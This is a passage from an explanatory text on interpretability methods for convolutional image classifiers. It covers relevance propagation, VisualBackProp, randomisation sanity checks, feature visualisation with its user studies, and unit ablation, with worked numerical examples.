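*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity to divide among the units of each layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, give the rule they use in all but the first layer, known as the z⁺-rule:

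$$
R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i\,w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}\,w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j .
$$

Here *R*<sub>j</sub> is the relevance of unit *j* in the later layer, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of unit *i* in the earlier one, and *w*⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule divides each later unit's relevance among the earlier units in proportion to what each contributed to it through positive weights.

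Suppose the earlier layer has two units, *a* = 2 and *b* = 4, and the later layer computes *u* = *a* + *b* = 6 and *v* = 3*a* − *b* = 2. The score is *u* + 1.5*v* = 9, so *u* has a relevance of 6 and *v* has a relevance of 3. Unit *u* received 2 from *a* and 4 from *b*, so it returns its relevance in the same proportion, 2 to *a* and 4 to *b*. Unit *v* received 6 from *a* and −4 from *b*. Only positive contributions count, so all of its relevance goes to *a*. The relevance of *a* is therefore 2 + 3 = 5 and that of *b* is 4. These add up to 9, which equals the score, and Gu and colleagues call a heatmap with this property *conservative*.

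Conservation is a bookkeeping property, and it does not make the shares right. In the same little network we can calculate gradient × input, and we can also set each unit to zero and recompute the score:

| Measure | *a* | *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Gradient × input | 11 | −2 | 9 |
| Fall in the score when the unit is set to zero | 5 | −2 | 3 |

LRP and gradient × input both produce attributions that sum to the score of 9. LRP assigns 4 of those points to *b* because its rule omits the negative weight through which *b* lowers *v*, but removing *b* would raise the score to 11. Gradient × input attributes the correct amount to *b* but too much to *a*.

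Gu and colleagues tested whether LRP heatmaps depend on the class. Using AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, they made four maps for each photograph: one for each of the three most probable classes, and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps looked almost identical by eye. They argue that this happens because relevance can only flow back through ReLUs and pooling positions that were active in the forward pass, and these are the same for every class. LRP may therefore not show why a network classified a sign as 50 rather than 80, since both maps would probably mark the whole sign. They propose computing a second map for the competing classes and subtracting it from the first.

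### VisualBackProp and what a steering network picks up

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, wanted heatmaps fast enough to run while a car drives. Most of them worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, on networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Their method uses no gradients:

1. Average all the feature maps of each convolutional layer, after the ReLU, into one map per layer.
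2. Scale the deepest average up to the size of the average one layer earlier, by spreading each value over the area its filter covered.
3. Multiply the two position by position.
4. Scale up the product, multiply it by the next earlier average, and continue to the input image.

If the deepest average is (0, 3), scaling it up gives (0, 0, 3, 3). Multiplying this by an earlier average of (2, 1, 0, 4) gives (0, 0, 0, 12). The deep layer removes earlier responses that did not carry through to it, and the earlier layer restores spatial detail. That detail matters for one of their steering networks, which takes a 640×135-pixel input but has final convolutional maps of only 1×17. A heatmap from that layer alone could separate left from right but not near from far.

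Bojarski and colleagues prove that, up to a constant *c*, a pixel of value *x* receives

$$
c\,x\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e ,
$$

where *P* runs over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer and *a*<sub>e</sub> are the activations along the path. The formula contains no weights. They argue that with small filters it still approximates a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer. The steering angle, however, comes from three fully connected layers after that, and these play no part in the heatmap. If someone reversed the sign of the final weights, so that the car turned left instead of right, every heatmap would stay the same.

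They trained two networks on 190,000 greyscale frames from a Udacity recording of real driving and kept 20,000 for testing. The second network had about twice the vertical field of view. During training, the heatmaps came to highlight lane markings, which nobody had labelled. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappeared and the heatmap highlighted the right one instead. Under patchy shadows, it highlighted the lane only where the lines were visible. It also left out lines that run across the road, which do not matter for steering.

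Two of their examples show possible faults. In a sharp turn, the network's steering was almost 21 degrees off, and the heatmap highlighted what they describe as a low-quality cue. In another scene, the heatmap highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings. An engineer would want to investigate this, because a network that steers by the car ahead may follow it out of the lane.

The heatmap cannot show whether the network used the cars to steer. Testing this would require erasing the cars from the frame and checking whether the steering angle changes. Bojarski and colleagues judged their heatmaps by eye, including when comparing them with LRP maps, which looked very similar. The speed gain is well measured, with each heatmap taking 2.0 milliseconds compared with 24.6 for LRP.

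### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues showed that judging heatmaps by eye is unreliable. They compared heatmaps for the Inception v3 network with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that traces outlines without a trained network. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. An outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the class "bird", but the edge detector would draw the same outline whichever network was being explained.

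They therefore proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back block by block, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it performed only at chance level on new images. In both tests, a heatmap that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially.

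| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | changes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline of the bird stays | signs change, outline of the digit stays |

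They judge that the first two methods pass and that guided backpropagation fails, as does Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The results for the last row depend on the measurement. The rank correlation between the old and new maps drops to zero almost at once if one keeps the plus and minus signs, but stays high if one ignores them, as in many published pictures.

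LRP has a similar problem. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps still show the structure of a bird after the weights in several blocks of the network are randomised.

Gradient × input produces these outlines because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Even if the gradient were random numbers, the result would be a noisy photograph with the bird still visible. For other methods, Adebayo and colleagues point to convolution as the cause. In a network with one filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby positions are active. That pattern is constant inside a uniform area and changes at edges, so even an untrained filter produces a heatmap of edges.

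### Objections to the test

The test became a standard check for new methods, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to object detectors. Several groups have since argued that the test's results are less reliable than they appear.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures in the original tests to the choice of images. The photographs in those tests usually show one centred object. If even a random network responds mainly to that object, the right heatmap looks the same before and after randomisation, and a good method fails the test. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso with a trained network but both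 objects with an untrained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. The paper shows only a handful of examples, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the final multiplication by the input image from integrated gradients. The similarity between maps made before and after randomising the network's layers then fell to almost half, and the maps looked random from the third randomised layer on. This suggests that the method had failed the sanity check largely because of that multiplication. They recommend comparing heatmaps with and without it, which takes an engineer no extra effort.

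The most damaging criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped to invent LRP, which does badly in the test, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their main argument is easy to check. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

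$$
\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},
$$

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance of the two maps, σ² their variances and *C* a small constant. With variances of 1, a covariance of 0.8 and *C* = 0.01, the factor is 0.80. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor falls to 0.005. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would thus get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

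Grad-CAM also does worse on SSIM than in the overall verdict of Adebayo and colleagues. In their plot for Inception v3, its similarity scores are the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed.

Binder and colleagues also question how much a heatmap should change when layers are randomised. Randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Residual connections also limit how much the network changes. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, because much of the signal had travelled along the shortcut around that layer. A heatmap that stayed similar was therefore correct.

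They compared the randomisation test with a check that covers parts of the photograph in order of their heatmap scores and records how fast the class score falls. They filled the covered patches from a blurred copy of the same photograph to keep the image halfway natural. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. The covering test is closer to what an engineer wants to know because it measures an effect on the output, but a partly blurred photograph is also unlike anything the network saw in training.

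*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for the randomisation test. The first averages heatmaps over several noisy copies of the input, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second replaces similarity measures with a check of whether the heatmap becomes more complex once all the weights are random.

People still use the original version of the randomisation test and read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, finds a low similarity after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But random dots would also have had a low similarity, and passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights somehow. Failing it is a reason to distrust a method, at least until someone has tried it on a task with more than one object.

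### Heatmaps from a recent driving model

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) reports figures for heatmaps from an existing driving model, TCP, in a simulated car. TCP uses a ResNet-34 to process the camera image, and Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a training objective that pushes its feature maps to respond in different places. They then drew heatmaps from the last layer of the ResNet with EigenCam, which extracts the dominant pattern in a layer's feature maps, and compared them with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights.

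| Simulated town | Share of the boxes that the heatmap covers: TCP | New model | Share of the heatmap that lies in boxes: TCP | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Town 2 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Town 3 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Town 5 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn interpret the higher coverage as stronger attention to the objects that matter. The right half of the table suggests that the heatmaps may simply be larger. If a heatmap covers three to five times as much of the boxes while the same share of it lies inside them, it must have grown by roughly that factor. Size alone can raise coverage, since a heatmap that marked the whole frame would cover every box. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the low share of the heatmap inside the boxes to small objects and to useful features outside the boxes. They may be right,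 but the figures don't show whether the heatmaps are better aimed or just bigger.

The new model drove better on one benchmark, where its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100. It ran fewer red lights but more stop signs. These results show the effect of the training objective and do not depend on the heatmaps.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated heatmap strength with the steering signal, which comes closer to a test of faithfulness. The correlations for the new model's two steering outputs were 0.12 and 0.19, so the heatmap accounts for about 1.5% and 3.5% of the variation in steering. The old model's correlations were −0.22 and −0.06. They count the positive signs in the new model's favour, but the old model's correlation is stronger for the first output.

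## Synthetic images of what a unit prefers

*Feature visualisation*, which many papers call activation maximisation, uses the same kind of gradient as a heatmap, but uses it to change the image. A program adjusts the pixels step by step until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, and the researcher then looks at the resulting synthetic image.

Searching a collection for the photographs that most activate a unit is easier than synthesising an image, but each photograph shows many things at once. If a unit's strongest images all contain dogs' faces, they don't show whether it responds to the eyes, the snout or the fur. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that made the synthetic method popular, argues that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them, because an image built from scratch should contain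 only what raises the activation. This is a strong claim, and other researchers have since tested it.

### Gradient ascent from noise

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard definition. Let *a*<sub>k</sub>(**x**) be the activation of unit *k* for the image **x**, usually averaged over the feature map. The aim is to find

$$
\mathbf{x}^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\,a_k(\mathbf{x}).
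$$

There is generally no practical way to find the true maximum, so the program climbs towards a local one by repeating the step

$$
\mathbf{x}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}+\eta\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial\mathbf{x}},
$$

where η sets the size of the step.

Take the edge filter whose rows are (−1, 0, 1), with its bias of −2, and let pixels range from 0 (black) to 10 (white). The search starts from grey noise:

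$$
\begin{pmatrix}4&5&6\\5&3&5\\4&6&6\end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\;\text{1 step}\;}\;
\begin{pmatrix}3&5&7\\4&3&6\\3&6&7\end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\;\text{4 more}\;}\;
\begin{pmatrix}0&5&10\\0&3&10\\0&6&10\end{pmatrix}
$$

At the start, the right column adds up to 17 and the left to 13, so the activation is 17 − 13 − 2 = 2. The gradient is the filter's weights. With η = 1, each step darkens every pixel in the left column by 1 and brightens every pixel in the right column by 1, until the pixels reach their limits. The activation rises to 8 after one step and to 28 after five.

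The middle column still holds its original noise because its weights are 0. The final activation is nearly three times the 10 that this filter reached on the bright stroke. The search maximises activation without requiring the image to resemble a photograph. Starting from uniform grey would have failed because the filter's sum would have been −2, so the ReLU's output and the gradient would both have been 0.

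The same search works for a whole class. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising the class score than by maximising the softmax confidence. The usual explanation is that the search can raise the confidence by lowering the scores of other classes. In the road-sign example, confidence in "limit 50" rises from 81% to 90% if the score for "limit 60" falls from 7 to 0, although the evidence for a 50 has not changed. But they allow that the softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

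### Why the plain search produces noise

In a deep network, the search described so far produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) points out that the search starts from random values and that nothing keeps it near real images, so it can use extreme pixels and fine regular patterns. Many small effects can add up to a strong activation. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 image has a gradient of magnitude 0.001, and the gradients stay constant, moving every number by 1 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 150, while the picture still looks like static.

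Olah and colleagues also trace some of the patterns in these images to the network's design. Pooling layers, and layers that move their filters by more than one pixel, produce a checkerboard in the gradient. Suppose a filter of width 3 with weights (1, 1, 1) moves along a row of seven pixels with a stride of 2. It covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 count twice, and the gradient of the summed output is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Ten steps of size 0.1 along this gradient turn a uniform row of 5s into (6, 6, 7, 6, 7, 6, 6), which has stripes even though the filter responds only to brightness.

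They say they do not fully understand these patterns, but they suspect a close link to *adversarial examples*, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify them.

### Penalties, random shifts and learned priors

One remedy is to charge the search for differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row, the program then maximises

$$
a_k(\mathbf{x})-\lambda\sum_i|x_{i+1}-x_i| ,
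$$

where the sum is the row's *total variation* and λ sets the price. The striped row above costs 4λ and a uniform row costs nothing. Unfortunately, a genuine edge from 0 to 10 costs 10λ, so the penalty also discourages edges that the unit really does respond to.

Shifting the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step avoids much of this problem. Away from the ends of a long row, the gradient of the striding filter alternates 1, 2, 1, 2. After a one-pixel shift it alternates 2, 1, 2, 1, so over many steps each pixel's gradient averages about 1.5 and the stripes cancel out. Real edges remain because the unit still responds when an edge moves a few pixels.

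The method in *Feature Visualization* runs for 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It also represents the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and rescales the waves so that fine patterns build up more slowly. Olah and colleagues could not settle whether this rescaling only speeds up the search or also changes the final image.

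A stronger remedy is a *learned prior*, for example an image generator trained on photographs, with the search limited to images the generator can make. These images look the most realistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. The weaker remedies have a milder form of the same problem, since raising λ smooths the picture without changing the unit.

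A single run also shows only one thing that activates the unit. For one unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the first result looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs from the training data were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. However, the reward can add unrelated details to the images just to make them differ.

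### Can people predict a unit's response?

If a picture explains a unit, it should help someone predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with units from many layers of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one from those that activated the unit most and one from those that activated it least, and had to pick the one that activated it more. The participant also saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs from ImageNet.

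The main experiment had ten participants. They chose correctly in 82±4% of trials with synthetic references and 92±2% with photographs (± two standard errors). Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references, and more often very confident.

The synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than the photographs that Borowski and colleagues included as a simple baseline. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed this and found no significant difference between laypeople and people familiar with convolutional networks. With one reference image instead of eighteen, accuracy fell to 65±5% for synthetic images and 73±4% for photographs. Many publications show just one synthetic image per unit, so the 65% figure is the relevant one for their readers.

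Choosing between extremes is about the easiest test possible, and Borowski and colleagues chose it deliberately to find an upper limit on how helpful the pictures are. The test also favours photographs, because the reference photographs and the correct answer come from the same end of the same ranking and may share a whole scene. A participant can match one beach with another without knowing which part of the beach activates the unit.

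Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed that shortcut. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each of two copies. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. This directly tests the claim that synthetic images isolate causes, since someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should expect covering the eyes to reduce its activation. The study had 323 online participants and two experts, and each online participant saw only one kind of reference image.

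| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60±3% |
| Synthetic | 68±4% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |

Even without reference images, people did better than chance, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. Synthetic images improved accuracy by about eight percentage points, and photographs improved it by nearly as much. If optimisation isolated causes in a way that people could use, synthetic images should have had a clear advantage on this task in particular.

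### Larger models are no easier to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine models and found that scale alone did not make units easier to interpret. One might have expected newer, larger networks to do better than GoogLeNet because they have room to give each feature its own unit. The models had between 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) and 89 million (a ConvNeXt), and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

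With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for all nine models. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its synthetic images noticeably more helpful, which fits the idea that the noise and the adversarial patterns are related.

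Researchers developed the visualisation recipe largely on GoogLeNet, which may put the other models at a disadvantage. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the reward for diversity to each model, but they could not revisit every choice. This caveat does not apply to the results for photographs, where scale brought no improvement either.

A slightly harder version of the task, run on two ResNet-50 models, took the strong photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of from the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and also dropped sharply with photographs. This result is more worrying for an engineer, because a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others do. If people cannot recognise that one, they are unlikely to recognise the ordinary frames from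 a car's camera.

Zimmermann and Brendel worked on all three of these studies, so replication by another group would be valuable, though not cheap. They estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Different activations on the way to the same class

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found a way to check visualisations without human participants. If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each class's output unit in GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). They then computed the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images at each layer.

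The results are scaled so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer these similarities, measured as correlations, are 0.30 and 0.20. If visualisations of cats correlate with photographs of cats at 0.21, they score (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1.

Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a class was about as unlike that class's photographs as photographs of other classes were. Similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues also tested photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. For most of the network, two such photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a matching photograph did, so the visualisations' unfamiliarity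 alone does not explain their low scores.

Low scores in the earliest layers may not matter, since a useful picture can have odd colours and textures. Low scores in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, are more concerning. But the correlation compares activations position by position, so an image with the right parts in unusual places would also score badly. Visualisations often repeat an object all over the picture, so some of the gap may come from layout. The experiment also covers only output units in one network, and hidden units might give a different result.

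### What a maximum leaves open

Their other main result is a theorem. It rests on the fact that the maximum and minimum of a function do not determine its other values. For an image with a single pixel *x* between 0 and 1, one line proves this:

$$
f(x)=x,\quad g(x)=x^{10}:\qquad f(0)=g(0)=0,\quad f(1)=g(1)=1,\quad\text{but}\quad f(0.8)=0.8,\quad g(0.8)\approx0.11 .
$$

*f* and *g* both reach their maximum for a white pixel and their minimum for a black one, so perfect visualisations of their extremes would be identical. But for a light grey pixel, *f* is close to its maximum while *g* is close to its minimum.

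The theorem extends this to images of any size. Suppose an observer knows where a unit's activation *f* is highest and lowest and what it is there, and uses any fixed rule *D* to predict *f* everywhere else. Then for every *f* there is another function *f*′ of the same type, with exactly the same maximum and minimum in the same places, for which

$$
\max_{x}\,\big|f'(x)-D(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.
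$$

Always guessing the midpoint between the two extremes is never wrong by more than this amount, so knowing where the extremes lie does not improve the guarantee. A companion theorem shows that the observer cannot reliably tell even whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Both hold for neural networks, including trained ones, and stronger assumptions help only in a few cases:

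| What the observer knows about the function | What the maximum and minimum then reveal |
|---|---|
| It is constant | every value |
| It is a straight line in one input | every value |
| It changes slowly, within a known and small enough limit | whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | at best, values to within a quarter of the range |
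| It is linear in several inputs, plus a constant | in general, not even which extreme a value is closer to |

The last row is surprising because a linear function is about as simple as a unit could be. Suppose one unit computes *x*₂ and another computes 1 − *x*₁, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both units reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, however, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The visualisation shows a dark pixel beside a bright one for both units, so it doesn't show which pixel each unit depends on.

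In practice, repeated runs would distinguish these two units, because a pixel that doesn't affect a unit keeps its starting noise, as in the middle column of the edge filter's patch. They would not distinguish *x* from *x*¹⁰.

The theorem describes the worst case and does not establish how often training produces units that mislead an observer, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. It is therefore compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. People's guesses can be right for many real units, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The argument also applies to top-activating photographs, because a few maxima do not determine a function either.

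Someone who controls a model can also make its visualisations misleading to outside assessors while keeping its behaviour on photographs practically the same.

### Visualisations as hypotheses

Defenders of the method can fairly answer that they never promised so much. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they treated it as one building block among several. Their work on the fur unit shows how to use it well. They formed a hypothesis from the synthetic images, used it to predict which photographs would activate the unit, and tested it on photographs that could have proved it wrong.

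Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside photographs from the data. In the 2021 occlusion test, people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one, which is a reason not to expect too much from the combination. But that test measured how well people could use a fixed set of pictures, not how good an engineer's ideas are when she can go on to check them.

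Synthetic images have an advantage for exploration because they can show patterns that the image collection lacks. If a unit in a sign classifier responds to a pattern that occurs in none of the test photographs, ranking those photographs will not reveal it. A visualisation might, and the engineer could then photograph or print the pattern and test the classifier on it.

### Matching real activations instead of maximising

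In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, rather than one that maximises activation. The references can be, for example, random images of a class or the image patches that most activate a hidden unit.

To compare two distributions, the program sorts both sets of values and pairs them by rank. Suppose a feature map has four positions, with the values (7, 1, 9, 8) for the current synthetic image and the sorted values 0, 0, 1 and 6 for a reference photograph. The highest current value, 9, gets the target 6, the next highest gets 1, and the other two get 0. In the original order, the targets are (0, 0, 6, 1), and the mean squared difference is (49 + 1 + 9 + 49)/4 = 27. Reducing this difference pushes three of the four positions down towards 0 or 1. Ordinary maximisation can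 keep all four high, which is why its pictures often contain many repeated eyes or wheels.

For hidden units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. This is meant to keep irrelevant features, such as the grass behind an animal, out of the synthetic image. The grass activates other units in the same photographs but contributes nothing to a unit that responds to ears.

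Görgün and colleagues made visualisations of ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50, then classified them with both that ResNet-50 and the image-text model CLIP. Of the older methods in the table, MACO refines Olah and colleagues' procedure, and DeepInversion already used some statistics of real activations.

| Images | ResNet-50 names the right class | CLIP names the right class |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' method | 21% | 7% |
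| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69% |

Even the network itself misclassifies most of the images in the first two rows. The search raised the target class's score, but another class usually scored higher. CLIP recognises VITAL's images almost as well as it recognises photographs. In a user study, 58 participants also rated them higher than the older methods' images and described them in words much closer to the true class name.

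These results are clear evidence that the pictures are easier to recognise, but weaker evidence that they faithfully show what the unit responds to. The references for "zebra" are photographs of zebras, so an image that matches their activations ought to look like a zebra, whichever part of the animal the class score depends on. The references can therefore reintroduce the correlations that optimisation was meant to remove, and the relevance weights prevent this only to the extent that the relevance scores are right. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same problem with their own check, which a realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to grass. The three main tasks in the study of 58 people could not detect this problem either, because participants judged how well a picture fits a word or some photographs, or what it shows, and did not predict how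 the unit would respond to a new image.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a whole population of images. They look for the population that stays as close as possible to natural images while reaching a chosen average activation. If *p*(*x*) is how common an image is in nature and *s*(*x*) the activation it causes, the solution is

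$$
q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z},
$$

where *Z* makes the shares add up to one and a larger β gives more weight to strong activations. For a unit that responds to road signs, with β = 1 and invented numbers, the formula works out like this:

| Kind of image | Share in nature | Activation | Share in the new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 90% | 0 | 34.2% |
| Partly hidden sign | 9% | 1 | 9.3% |
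| Clear sign | 1% | 5 | 56.5% |
| Meaningless fine pattern | 0% | 50 | 0% |

Plain maximisation would choose the pattern in the last row. Here that row stays at zero because such images do not occur in nature, however strongly they activate the unit. The population also includes some weaker cases that a list of the top nine photographs would leave out. With β = 2, clear signs would make up 99% of the population.

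There is no known formula for *p*(*x*) for photographs, so the method generates images with a diffusion model and uses the activation to steer it. Other recent methods steer a generator with text prompts, which limits them to what a short phrase can describe. Steering by the activation avoids that limit, but the result still depends on how well the generator models natural images, and it may model a rare temporary sign poorly. The experiments used features extracted from mixtures of units in DINOv3, a vision transformer, so it is still unclear how well the method works for single units in a convolutional network.

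## Switching units off

Synthetic images show what raises a unit's activation, but researchers need ablation to find out whether the network's output depends on that unit. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) removes a unit's influence by clamping its activation to the same value for every image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) also allows random replacement values, as long as they don't depend on the image, because otherwise the unit could still pass on information about it.

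Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for image *x*, and let *f*(*x*; *a*<sub>k</sub>←*v*) be its output when unit *k* has the value *v* instead of its own activation. For a performance measure *Q*, the importance of the unit is the average fall

$$
I_k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,Q(f(x))-Q(f(x;\,a_k\leftarrow v))\,\big].
$$

The result depends on *v*, *Q* and the images used for the average. All the network's other weights stay fixed, because retraining can hide how much the trained network depended on the units that were switched off. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed a quarter of the filters in one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. A single round of retraining brought top-5 accuracy back to within one percentage point of the original, which shows that the network could learn to do without filters it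 had depended on.

### Four ways to remove a unit

The VGG-19 in that experiment used batch normalisation, and Meyes and colleagues removed a filter by setting its weights and bias to zero. As in the earlier example of batch normalisation, the output is then a constant that need not be 0:

$$
\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}.
$$

With γ = 1, μ = −2, σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The "removed" unit now outputs 2.1 at every position of every image. If its sums followed a bell curve before removal, its output exceeded 2.1 at only about 2% of positions.

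With μ = 2 instead, the result would be −1.9, which the ReLU would turn into 0, so the unit would be switched off. Zeroing weights can therefore switch some units off and leave others permanently on. Meyes and colleagues describe zeroing weights and biases but do not mention γ and β. If those stayed in place, some of the filters they counted as removed were still sending a constant signal. Their other network, a small one for handwritten digits, had no biases or batch normalisation, so zeroing the weights did remove its units.

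The safer method is to overwrite the feature map after batch normalisation and the ReLU. The new value can be zero, the unit's mean over a set of reference images, or its value on another image (*resampling*). These choices also give different results. Unit A from the earlier example responds to the digit 5, averages 0.5 on the 50 km/h sign and has a weight of 2 towards "limit 50". Suppose its mean over all training images is 0.1, and its activation on another photograph containing a 5 is 0.6. The last row uses the batch normalisation values above and ignores the shortcut.

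| What the engineer does to unit A | Its average output | Score for "limit 50" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 9 | 81% |
| Sets the output to zero | 0 | 8 | 60% |
| Fixes the output at its mean | 0.1 | 8.2 | 65% |
| Substitutes the value from the other photograph | 0.6 | 9.2 | 84% |
| Sets the weights to zero | 2.1 | 12.2 | 99% |

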